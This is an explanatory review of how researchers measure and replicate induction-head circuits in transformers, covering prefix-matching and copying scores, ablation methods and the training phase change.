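# Replicable measurements for mapping neural-network circuits across architectures

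## Circuits, replication and the choice of simple test cases

In neural-network research, a circuit is a set of a model's components and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour. Engineers choose a network's overall design, but training sets its numerical weights, often billions of them, and nobody writes down how those weights produce a given output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, proposed the circuit as a unit of study. There, a circuit meant a few features that the network detects, such as curves or car wheels, and the weights that link them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and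 colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers on language models later widened the term to cover links between whole components.

A finding about a circuit starts as a claim about one trained model. Other researchers can check it only if it comes with a measurement they can repeat, and it is much more useful if the measurement gives similar results on models the original team never examined. One of the best-studied circuits is the induction circuit, a pair of components that continues repeated text. It occurs in transformers, the type of network used in most current language models.

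### How a transformer moves information

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most circuit researchers use the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers that each add to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output back, so later components can use information from earlier ones. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

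Most layers have two parts. One, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. The other is a group of attention heads, and these are what carry information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. In symbols, if x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head adds to position i the sum

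Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where the attention weights A_ij come from the products x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, rescaled so that they are positive and sum to one. The matrices W_Q and W_K settle where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call that half of the computation the QK circuit. W_V and W_O settle what the head writes once it attends somewhere, which is the OV circuit. Researchers can study the two halves separately, and this makes a head much easier to analyse than its size suggests.

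### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A turns up again. B is then a good guess for what comes next. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with the surname Dursley, which a tokeniser may split into "D", "urs" and "ley". A model that has met the name once and now reaches "D" again should predict "urs". Two heads in different layers can do it:

1. At "urs", a previous-token head attends to the position just before and copies what it finds there. The residual stream at "urs" now carries a mark that amounts to "the token before this one was D".
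2. At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with the marks at all the earlier positions. The best match is at "urs", because its mark is "D".
3. The induction head therefore attends to "urs" and copies its identity forward, which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

The rule is an algorithm that works for any A and B, so a table of common word pairs could not replace it.

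*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains in a footnote why one layer is not enough. A head computes its attention weight from what is stored at the two positions it compares, which in the first layer is just the two tokens themselves. The weight from the second "D" to "urs" can therefore depend on "D" and "urs", but not on which token came before "urs", because no earlier head has added that information to the position. According to Elhage and colleagues, one-layer models learn a cruder kind of copying, in which a head attends back to tokens that plausibly follow the current one, based on training statistics, and makes them more likely to be predicted. This helps with ordinary prose but fails on unfamiliar combinations.

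Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the architecture to supply what was missing. They made each position's key, the vector against which a head matches, a blend of its own key and its predecessor's. Ordinary one-layer models hardly use earlier text to predict later text, but one-layer models with this change became much better at it.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that the size of a one-layer model must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. They measure size as the number of heads times the embedding dimension (the length of the vectors) times the bits of numerical precision. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows logarithmically with input length. The proof imagines that Alice holds a string of bits and Bob wants one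 of them, at a position only he knows. They interleave her bits with his markers so that the correct induction output is the bit he wants. In a one-layer model each head's output is a weighted average, so Alice can summarise her share of it in a message whose length depends on the model's size. Bob can't recover an arbitrary bit of a long string from a short message, so the model has to be large.

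This theorem is weaker in practice than the title suggests. A single layer with 12 heads, an embedding of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision has a size of about 147,000 on this measure, and the theorem does not rule out that such a layer could do the task on a text of 512 tokens. For models people train, the better evidence is that induction heads form in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the positive result for two layers to induction heads that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

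An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not whether the model's output depends on that information. Ablation tests this by removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, and running the model again. If the behaviour weakens, the component was contributing to it in that model.

### Four things called replication

General usage in computing only partly settles what "replication" means for a circuit. *Artifact Review and Badging*, a policy of the computing society ACM, uses "reproducibility" when an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' materials, and "replicability" when it does so with its own. ACM previously used the two terms the other way round, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. Both definitions depend on who does the work and whose materials they use. For a circuit, the model they study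 matters at least as much, and there are four cases to distinguish.

The least demanding kind of replication is to rerun the same analysis with the same code, model and data, and even this often fails. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by executing it, and applied it to 30 projects, 20 by other AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. The standard was strict, since one failed check in any of three runs counted as a failure, and the checklist penalised repetitive code as well as wrong numbers. But some failures affected the findings. In one agent's project, the main measure of a circuit came out at 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66 because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. A successful rerun shows that an experiment was reported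 accurately, but it is no evidence that the experiment was a good one.

A re-analysis keeps the trained model and changes the prompts or the method. A circuit that is identical on every rerun can still change under re-analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits change when researchers merely resample the input data, and rewording the prompts can change them more. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used sentences from several templates to test whether a small language model, GPT-2 small, makes verbs agree with their subjects, and extracted a circuit for each sentence. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, and the groups shared almost no connections, even though the behaviour was the same in grammatical terms.

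*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats every trained model as one instance, fixed by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A refit keeps the architecture and data the same but starts training from different random initial parameters. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason for "layer 4, head 2" to do the same job in two refits. This rules out circuit claims that identify heads only by layer and number, and comparing refits requires a way to recognise a head by what it does.

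Different architectures have different components. A larger transformer still has attention heads, but a state-space model has none, because it carries a fixed-size state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. A score based on attention patterns therefore can't be computed for it. Researchers need a measurement that means the same thing in both architectures before they can conclude much from agreement between two results.

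### Why it matters whether circuits recur

Comparing circuits across refits and architectures provides evidence about what Olah and colleagues called universality, the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They compared circuit research to anatomy, suggesting that people would hardly study any species beyond humans and a few domestic animals if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues did not think this would be fatal to circuit research, but it would make the work far less valuable, since each result would stop being useful when its model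 was replaced.

Universality matters more for language models than the anatomy comparison suggests, because so many of the detailed results come from toy or small models. Rai and colleagues point out that without universality, every new model and task would need its own investigation.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors, and units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four well-known vision networks, but they called this evidence anecdotal. To show that a circuit recurs, they said, one should find the same features across several layers and then the same pattern of weights between them, which they could not yet do. They left open whether recurrence is general or limited to a few simple visual features.

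### Starting with the simplest circuits

The induction circuit is a convenient place to test universality, partly because the test doesn't need natural text. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A random sequence has no grammar or stock phrases, so a head cannot succeed on it by attending to words that usually go together. Anyone can generate such sequences for any language model, and the right answer at each position in the second copy is known. The prefix-matching score, the standard test for these heads, relies on such sequences.

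It also helps to have worked out the algorithm beforehand. The two-head account predicts a previous-token head in an earlier layer, an induction head that depends on it, and weights of a particular form. Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of a two-layer model and found strong signs of both matching and copying in all its induction heads, though they did not regard their summary statistic as proof. Olah and colleagues had argued that small circuits are falsifiable in this way, since someone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. However, Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm for induction, open to models that store each token's position in the residual stream, so correct behaviour on repeated random tokens does not show which algorithm a model uses.

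Small models also take less compute to test, so researchers can ablate every head in turn and repeat the exercise throughout training. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 such ablations in a study of 34 transformers, but had none for their full-scale models. They estimate that the compute needed for a complete set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much.

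There is also reason to expect induction heads in particular to recur. Trott argues that good candidates for a general mechanism have a function that can be stated in the units the model processes and that plainly helps with the task it was trained on. Induction heads meet both criteria because they operate on tokens, and repeating an earlier sequence is an obvious way to predict the next token. The imaginary "noun phrase heads" that Trott describes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* are a weaker candidate, since noun phrases are a linguist's category and a model might divide up the work differently. Trott adds that a mechanism can be more interesting if it extends to abstract cases, and some induction heads seem to match on similar meanings as well as identical tokens.

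Researchers may have chosen these circuits because they are easy to measure, and the same qualities may make them untypical. A test on random tokens deliberately removes grammar, meaning and factual knowledge, which are most of what people want explained in a language model. The two-head account also covers only attention, whereas MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues said they had much less success understanding those layers. Wu and colleagues conclude from the verb-agreement result that a comprehensive circuit for an ordinary task may be unachievable, because the task can be phrased in endless ways.

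Trott faced a version of this objection when choosing previous-token heads for a study of refits, and replied that an easy case gives a lower bound, because generalisation should work there if it is a realistic goal at all. That seems right, and the prospects for universality would be poor if even previous-token heads or induction heads failed to recur. But circuits for grammar or factual recall may still differ between models even if these simpler heads recur, and only tests on those circuits can show whether they do.

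## The prefix-matching score for induction heads

When a token appears a second time, an induction head should attend to the token that followed it the first time. The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head gives to that position on repeated sequences of random tokens. Calculating it takes a few lines of code and access to the model's attention weights, with no training, and it has become a standard way to look for induction heads in a new model.

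### How to calculate it

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give the plainest formula. Draw N random tokens, write them out twice in the same order, and run the model on all 2N. If a_{i,j} is a head's attention weight from position i to position j, its score is

1/(N−1) · Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, summed over i from N+1 to 2N−1

The token at position i in the second copy first occurred at i−N, so the token that followed it was at i−N+1. A head's attention weights at any position add up to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

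Here is an invented example with N = 4, in which the model reads K R T M K R T M.

| Position in second copy | Token | What followed it before | Target position | Attention to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K | R | 2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | R | T | 3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | T | M | 4 | 0.7 |

This head scores (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.80. A head that spread its attention evenly over every position available to it would give its targets 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, and score about 0.17. The formula stops before position 8, whose target, the K at position 5, is already in the second copy. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) includes that last position and divides by N. With the 50 tokens the paper normally uses, this can change a score by at most 0.02.

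The score for evenly spread attention falls quickly as the sequence gets longer, to about 0.014 for N = 50 and 0.0007 for N = 1,000, the length that Bajaj and colleagues use. A score of 0.2 would be far above chance at either length, though it would mean almost nothing in the four-token example.

The choice of tokens also affects the score. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) excludes the 4% most common and 4% least common tokens in the vocabulary, so that scores depend less on what the model memorised in training. It also never uses a token twice within one random sequence. Otherwise a token could have two different successors, and a head that performed induction correctly would score lower if it attended to the one the score doesn't count.

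They also vary the length of the sequence, from 25 to 223 tokens. They say this is because the model they studied accepts long inputs, but varying the length also prevents a false positive. If N were fixed, the target would always be exactly N−1 places back, so a head that attended to that distance regardless of content would get a perfect score. Such a head may be unlikely, but varying N rules it out with almost no extra work.

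In the original version, Olsson and colleagues used four copies of 25 tokens, preceded by a start-of-sequence token, and averaged over ten examples. By the fourth copy, each token has three earlier successors, so the score depends on whether one adds or averages the attention to them. The pseudo-code from Bansal and colleagues adds it. With averaging, even a perfect head could not score much above 0.6, because it has to divide a fixed amount of attention among the successors. Olsson and colleagues report scores as high as 0.94, so they must also have added the attention, although their description mentions only an average. The two-copy version avoids this problem.

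### An index that is off by one

If the code uses i−N instead of i−N+1, it measures duplicate-token attention, which is attention from a token to its own earlier occurrence. In the example, the targets would become positions 1, 2 and 3. The head in the table has at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of its attention left for them, so its score would drop from 0.80 to 0.20 or less. A head that only located repeats, without doing any induction, would score close to 1.

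The mistake is easy to miss because duplicate-token heads exist, so the faulty code still returns a plausible list of high scorers. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) makes it in its written procedure. The paper first defines the score correctly, as attention to tokens identical to the one the model should produce next, but its step-by-step procedure measures each token's attention to its own previous occurrence. The paper's code may well use the right index, but a reader who followed the written procedure would rank heads by duplicate-token attention.

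The wording in the original paper can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues at first correctly defined the targets as tokens "preceded by the current token", but a September 2022 correction changed this to tokens "followed by" the current one. Taken literally, this means the token *before* the earlier occurrence, at i−N−1. The next sentence of the definition clarifies that the target is the token that induction would suggest comes next. It is still safer to copy the formula than the prose, and to test the code on made-up attention patterns. A pattern with all its weight at i−N+1 should score 1, and one with all its weight at i−N should score 0.

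### Copying and previous-token scores

Prefix matching depends only on where a head attends, which the QK circuit determines. Under the definition that Olsson and colleagues adopted, an induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.) The copying score measures this second property, which depends on the OV circuit.

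To calculate the score, they run the model on 25 random tokens, take what the head adds to the residual stream, and convert that directly into changes in the logits. They subtract the average change and set any negative values to zero. The score is the attended-to token's share of the total increase across all tokens in the sample. If the increases are 3 for the attended-to token and 1.5 and 0.5 for two others, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

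Olsson and colleagues rescale the copying score to run from −1 to 1, whereas Bansal and colleagues leave it unscaled. The same score of 0.2 is therefore somewhat above the midpoint on the rescaled version but a fifth of the maximum on the unscaled one.

The copying score also leaves out anything a head contributes through later layers. Aoyama and colleagues note this limitation in their own version, which they call logit attribution. If a later component has to process a head's output before it affects the prediction, the head can matter a great deal and still get a low copying score.

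The previous-token score is simpler: it is the average attention from each position i to position i−1. It is used to find the first head in the two-head induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues measure it on ordinary text from the training distribution. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) measures it on random tokens instead and adds a "self" score for attention to the current position. A model with one head that scores highly on previous-token attention and another that scores highly on prefix matching has the parts for an induction circuit, but the scores do not establish that the second head uses the first head's output.

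### Checking the scores against the weights

Olsson and colleagues checked for that connection in small models with attention layers and no MLPs, where they could work out from a head's weights what it should do.

For copying, Olsson and colleagues multiplied a head's OV weights by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The product has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. A copying head should have large positive numbers on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. The sum of the diagonal entries equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change. They therefore divided the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is near 1 when nearly all the eigenvalues are positive,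 and the copying score correlated well with it.

For prefix matching, the calculation has to include the earlier head:

1. Measure how strongly each head in the earlier layers attends to the previous token.
2. For each of those heads, compute the matrix W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ W_E. Here W_E turns tokens into vectors, W_Q and W_K belong to the suspected induction head, and W_O′ and W_V′ belong to the earlier one. An entry in this matrix is the amount by which the current token favours positions whose *preceding* token was some given token, using only information that the earlier head supplied.
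3. Add these matrices together, weighting each by the result of step 1.
4. Take the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal and also of the eigenvalues.

A large positive trace means that the head favours positions where the preceding token matches the current one, as the two-head account predicts. The trace also correlated well with the prefix-matching score. This correlation is good evidence for the score because the two calculations have little in common. The score uses attention on random sequences, while the trace comes almost entirely from the weights. Some of the correlation may reflect only the gap between a few strong induction heads and the many heads that do no induction, so it does not show that small differences in score are meaningful.

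The check also leaves out the second algorithm for induction, which the small models cannot use because they do not store positions in the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this algorithm in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In it, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there. A head that works this way can have a high prefix-matching score and a low trace, because it never uses the previous-token head's output.

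In models with MLPs, a head's score can also depend on an MLP's output. Fittschen and colleagues tested a 12-layer model of 127 million parameters, in which a layer-5 induction head scored 0.70 and a layer-1 previous-token head scored 0.99 on its own test. When they set the output of the first layer's MLP to zero, both scores dropped to 0.03. When they instead replaced that output with its average, a constant vector that carries no information about the text, the scores recovered to 0.80 and 1.00. The previous-token head apparently used the constant to determine which position to attend to. A head's score therefore depends on the rest of the model, and a change elsewhere can eliminate it even if the head's own weights stay the same.

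### Three heads in a large model

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour because weights are much more complicated to analyse in large models with MLPs. They calculated the trace for heads in their larger models, but report its correlation with the prefix-matching score only for the small models. From a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, they picked out three heads that qualify as induction heads on the behavioural scores. Each did something different on structured text.

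| Head | Layer | Prefix matching | Copying (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in the paper's text) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The first head repeats names and phrases that have already appeared. When the model reads the same sentences in English, French and German, the second head attends to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word in the current one. Olsson and colleagues tested the third head on lines built from four templates, such as a month followed by an animal. Each line ended in a number that identified its template. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which follows the same template, rather than "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

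The two scores rank these heads differently. The best copier has the lowest prefix-matching score, and the translation head matches prefixes well but copies much less strongly. Its weaker copying makes sense, because on real text it often outputs a different word from the one it attends to. Olsson and colleagues also noticed that the head did not always directly promote the correct translation, and guessed that later layers process its output further. An analyst who required a high copying score would have excluded one of the most interesting heads in the model. The researchers chose these three examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common such heads are.

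### Two outside replications

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment, and printed two replications with the paper.

Adam Scherlis reported on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with two-layer attention-only transformers. Induction heads reliably appeared in the second layer, with previous-token heads in the first, often one of each. The group then tested how much of each head's usefulness the standard account could explain. They replaced only the head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the resulting loss (the model's prediction error) with the loss after ablating the head. In an invented example, the loss is 3.00 normally, 3.20 without the head and 3.07 with the idealised pattern, so the idealised pattern recovers 0.13 of the 0.20 increase caused by removing the head, or 65%.

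For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, an idealised pattern that attended to the first token in the text and to exact matches of the current token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens, where A B C earlier in the text makes C more likely after A B, recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

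The prefix-matching score can't distinguish heads that match on one token from heads that match on several, because in a repeated random sequence, almost every position that matches on one token also matches on the two or three before it. It also can't detect inexact matching, because random tokens provide no inexact matches. A head can therefore score close to 1 and still do a good deal on real text that exact matching on a single token doesn't describe.

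Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, which anyone can download. He used a passage from Harry Potter with its first paragraph repeated. He found candidate induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. In both heads, virtually every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it in the original.

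Scherlis's result is better evidence about mechanism, while Lieberum's better supports the claim that the definition carries over to models that other people trained. Lieberum sensibly called his heads "potential" induction heads. In ordinary prose, a head can attend to a word because it commonly comes next, which random tokens are meant to rule out. Repeating a whole paragraph verbatim reduces this problem but does not remove it.

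### Sequence lengths and thresholds in later work

Later researchers have kept the idea but changed most of the settings. The table includes *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), in which Crosbie and Shutova scored every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

| Study | Tokens × copies | Scores used | How the researchers select heads |
|---|---|---|---|
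| Olsson and colleagues | 25 × 4 | Prefix matching and copying | High on both, no fixed cut-off |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 × 4 | Prefix matching and copying | High on both, no fixed cut-off |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 × 4 | Prefix matching | Top 1% or 3% of heads |
| Doan and colleagues | 50 × 4 | Prefix matching | Highest-ranked heads, up to 3% |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50 × 2, fewer for short contexts | Mainly prefix matching | Best head in the model |
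| Fittschen and colleagues | 128 × 2 | Prefix matching | Score above 0.3 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 × 2 | Prefix matching | Highest-ranked heads, up to 300 |

Selecting the top 3% of heads by score always returns the same number of heads, even from a model that has no induction heads. A fixed threshold can return none, so it is better suited to questions such as when induction heads first appear in training. But any particular threshold is a convention. Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance, and there is no theoretical reason for the specific thresholds that Fittschen and colleagues use, 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads.

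Their threshold of 0.3 is safe for their own sequences, on which an untrained model scores about 0.006, but it would be useless on very short ones. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models with a context of only four tokens, enough for two copies of a two-token sequence. A head that spreads its attention evenly would then score (1/3 + 1/4)/2, or about 0.29, and almost qualify as an induction head. Aoyama and colleagues calculate separately what counts as random attention, and anyone testing models with short contexts should do the same.

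Raw values from different papers may not be comparable even when the models are closely related. Crosbie and Shutova report that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with a maximum of 0.98. Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 for the slightly later Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which would put most of its heads above 0.3. The longer sequences seem unlikely to cause this difference, since they make a high score by chance less likely. The two papers probably don't measure quite the same thing, although both describe the same score. Rankings of heads within one study are more reliable than comparisons of values between studies.

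### Whether a head also has to copy

Most of the later studies in the table dropped the copying score. Crosbie and Shutova argue that prefix matching is enough, because a high prefix-matching score specifically indicates an induction head, whereas less relevant heads often also have high copying scores. Doan and colleagues agree that a high prefix-matching score alone "robustly flags" induction heads.

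Both pairs of scores they rely on come from Bansal and colleagues, who measured all 4,608 heads in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model. Few heads scored highly on prefix matching, while many more scored highly on copying. Bansal and colleagues also removed heads in order, starting with those that mattered least for 14 language tasks, and added up the remaining heads' scores. The total for prefix matching fell little until they had removed about 40% of heads. The total for copying fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads must be able to copy to some degree.

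This is a good argument against using the copying score alone. It does much less to show that prefix matching is sufficient, because knowing that many copying heads are not induction heads doesn't tell us whether heads that match prefixes also copy. The more relevant evidence is that Olsson and colleagues found positive copying scores to be more common among heads with positive prefix-matching scores, especially those with the highest scores. Aoyama and colleagues likewise report a high correlation between prefix matching and logit attribution. But there are exceptions, including the translation head, which is a mild one, and some heads in larger models that attend to the expected token and then make it less likely.

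Prefix matching alone seems reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, since it takes little compute and few heads pass. Crosbie and Shutova call their heads "behavioural" induction heads, treat the score as a proxy, and say that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification. Anyone who wants to claim that a shortlisted head copies can measure copying directly. Ablation is a more demanding test, which checks whether the model depends on the head.

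Attention alone is a weaker basis for tracing how a head came to exist. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate which training examples contributed most to a particular head. They use the prefix-matching score to find the head and follow its development, but their method allows a separate function, the probe, to represent what the head does. The influence of a training example z on the head is

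−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where L(z) is the model's loss on that example, f is the probe, H describes the curvature of the loss, and both gradients cover only the head's own weights. When they removed or duplicated the most influential examples during training, up to 10% of the total, the prefix-matching scores of the target heads developed more slowly or more quickly. Doing the same with random examples had no such effect.

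If f were the prefix-matching score, its gradient with respect to the head's own W_V and W_O would always be zero, because the head computes its attention pattern before its output and these matrices affect only the output. A probe based on the QK circuit alone would therefore tend to miss training examples that mainly shaped what the head writes, and it should identify the relevant data less well than a probe that also measures the head's effect on the next token.

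## Causal tests of induction heads in small models

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, but a model might predict just as well without that head. Olsson and colleagues tested this by disabling heads one at a time and measuring how the model's predictions changed. Later studies of induction heads have used much the same design.

The 34 transformers include twelve small ones with one to six layers, half with MLPs and half with only attention layers. Another twelve have the same designs but were trained on a dataset of books. Six more are full-scale models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the last four are from an experiment with a modified architecture.

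The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations, many of them on the same heads at different points in training. The small models have 12 heads per layer, so a series of six models, with one to six layers, has 252 heads. The researchers saved each model at 200 points during training, and ablating every head at every point takes 50,400 runs for one series. Each run covered 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. They did no ablations on the full-scale models, so all the causal evidence in the paper comes from models with at most six layers.

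### What to put in place of a head's output

To disable a head, researchers replace its output with something else, and the result depends on what they choose. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three usual choices. If h(x) is the head's output on text x, they are:

| Method | Replacement for h(x) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | The effect of the head adding nothing at all |
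| Mean ablation | The average of h over many texts | The effect of losing whatever varies between texts |
| Resample ablation | h(x′), where x′ is another text drawn at random | The effect of giving later layers the head's output for the wrong text |

Olsson and colleagues used zero ablation, the simplest method, but it can disrupt later layers even when the removed head carried no information. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every text, training will have adjusted the later layers to that vector. Fittschen and colleagues had this problem with an MLP. Zeroing it made an induction head's score collapse, but the score recovered when they used the MLP's average output instead.

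Mean and resample ablation keep a model closer to its usual activations, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). They delete only information that varies across the chosen texts, so they miss anything a head does identically on all of them. The mean can also be a value the head never produces. For example, if a head outputs +1 on half the texts and −1 on the other half, the mean is 0.

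Resample ablation always uses a real output, but combines it with activations from a different text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* why such mixtures can be abnormal. Suppose that all of a model's normal states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that enough swaps will produce abnormal states for almost any shape of normal region.

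An intervention that puts the model in an abnormal state can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, in which case the experiment measures the wrong mechanism. The abnormality is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks have no ground truth to show which interventions work for the right reason.

Li and Janson argue that ablation can hurt a model by deleting information it needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call "spoofing". To estimate how much spoofing matters, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. A constant contains no information about the text, so if another method does more damage than the best constant, the excess can't come from lost information.

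They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of what the three standard methods measured was therefore spoofing. These figures come from one task in one model, so they can't be used to correct the 2022 results, but they are a good reason not to treat a large drop after zero ablation as proof that a head carried important information.

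Zero ablation can still give sound conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used it on circuits in models of up to 4 billion parameters and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. Repeating an experiment this way is sensible, especially because the circuits that automated methods find can also depend on the type of ablation.

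### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Removing a head can change what later heads copy, and it can also change where they attend. In a full ablation, Olsson and colleagues set the head's output to zero and let the model recompute everything that follows. They also used a pattern-preserving ablation, which has two steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, while forcing all the heads to use the recorded weights.

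A full ablation measures a head's total effect. A pattern-preserving ablation freezes the attention weights, so it leaves out any effect the head has through later heads' attention. This omission matters a great deal for previous-token heads, which supply the information about the preceding token that the induction head matches against. With its attention frozen, the induction head still attends to the right token after a previous-token head is ablated. The test can therefore make a previous-token head look unimportant even when induction would fail without it.

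The paper's main results all use the pattern-preserving version. Its advantage is that fixing the attention weights makes a head's effect almost purely additive in a model without MLPs. Ablating the head is then equivalent to subtracting its contributions from the logits, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The disadvantage is that the second run applies the intact model's attention weights to a residual stream that the ablation has altered, a combination that never occurs in normal use.

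### The in-context learning score

The researchers also needed a number for how much a model benefits from context. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, and it tends to fall later in a text because there is more to go on. The in-context learning score is

S = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. A higher score means that the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. Olsson and colleagues usually define the score the other way round, as L₅₀₀ − L₅₀, which makes it negative, but when they discuss how much in-context learning a model does, they give positive numbers. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, also use the positive version, which they call the token-loss difference.

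The score is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 nats means that, on a geometric average over texts, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). The choice of 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions gave similar results.

The score is a poor measure of a model's general ability. After early training, it is about 0.4 nats for models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better throughout the text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so it largely cancels in the subtraction.

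The in-context learning score also differs from few-shot accuracy, which is how well a model performs a task after seeing examples in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model without counting its loss on tokens it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. These made up 31.7% of the training tokens. The model's in-context learning score got worse during training, yet the model was almost as accurate as an ordinary one on few-shot tasks that require more than copying. The score seems mainly to measure how well a model uses repeated text.

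### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues found that the in-context learning score rose abruptly, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. The researchers call this transition the phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. The timing is approximate, since the researchers elsewhere place the transition at 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models.

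The timing fits the idea that induction heads cause the improvement, but something else might cause both the heads and the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be learning at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction and other mechanisms possible at once. The training schedule may also have an influence. They saw no scheduled change that matched the phase change, but the learning rate was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase-change window for small models.

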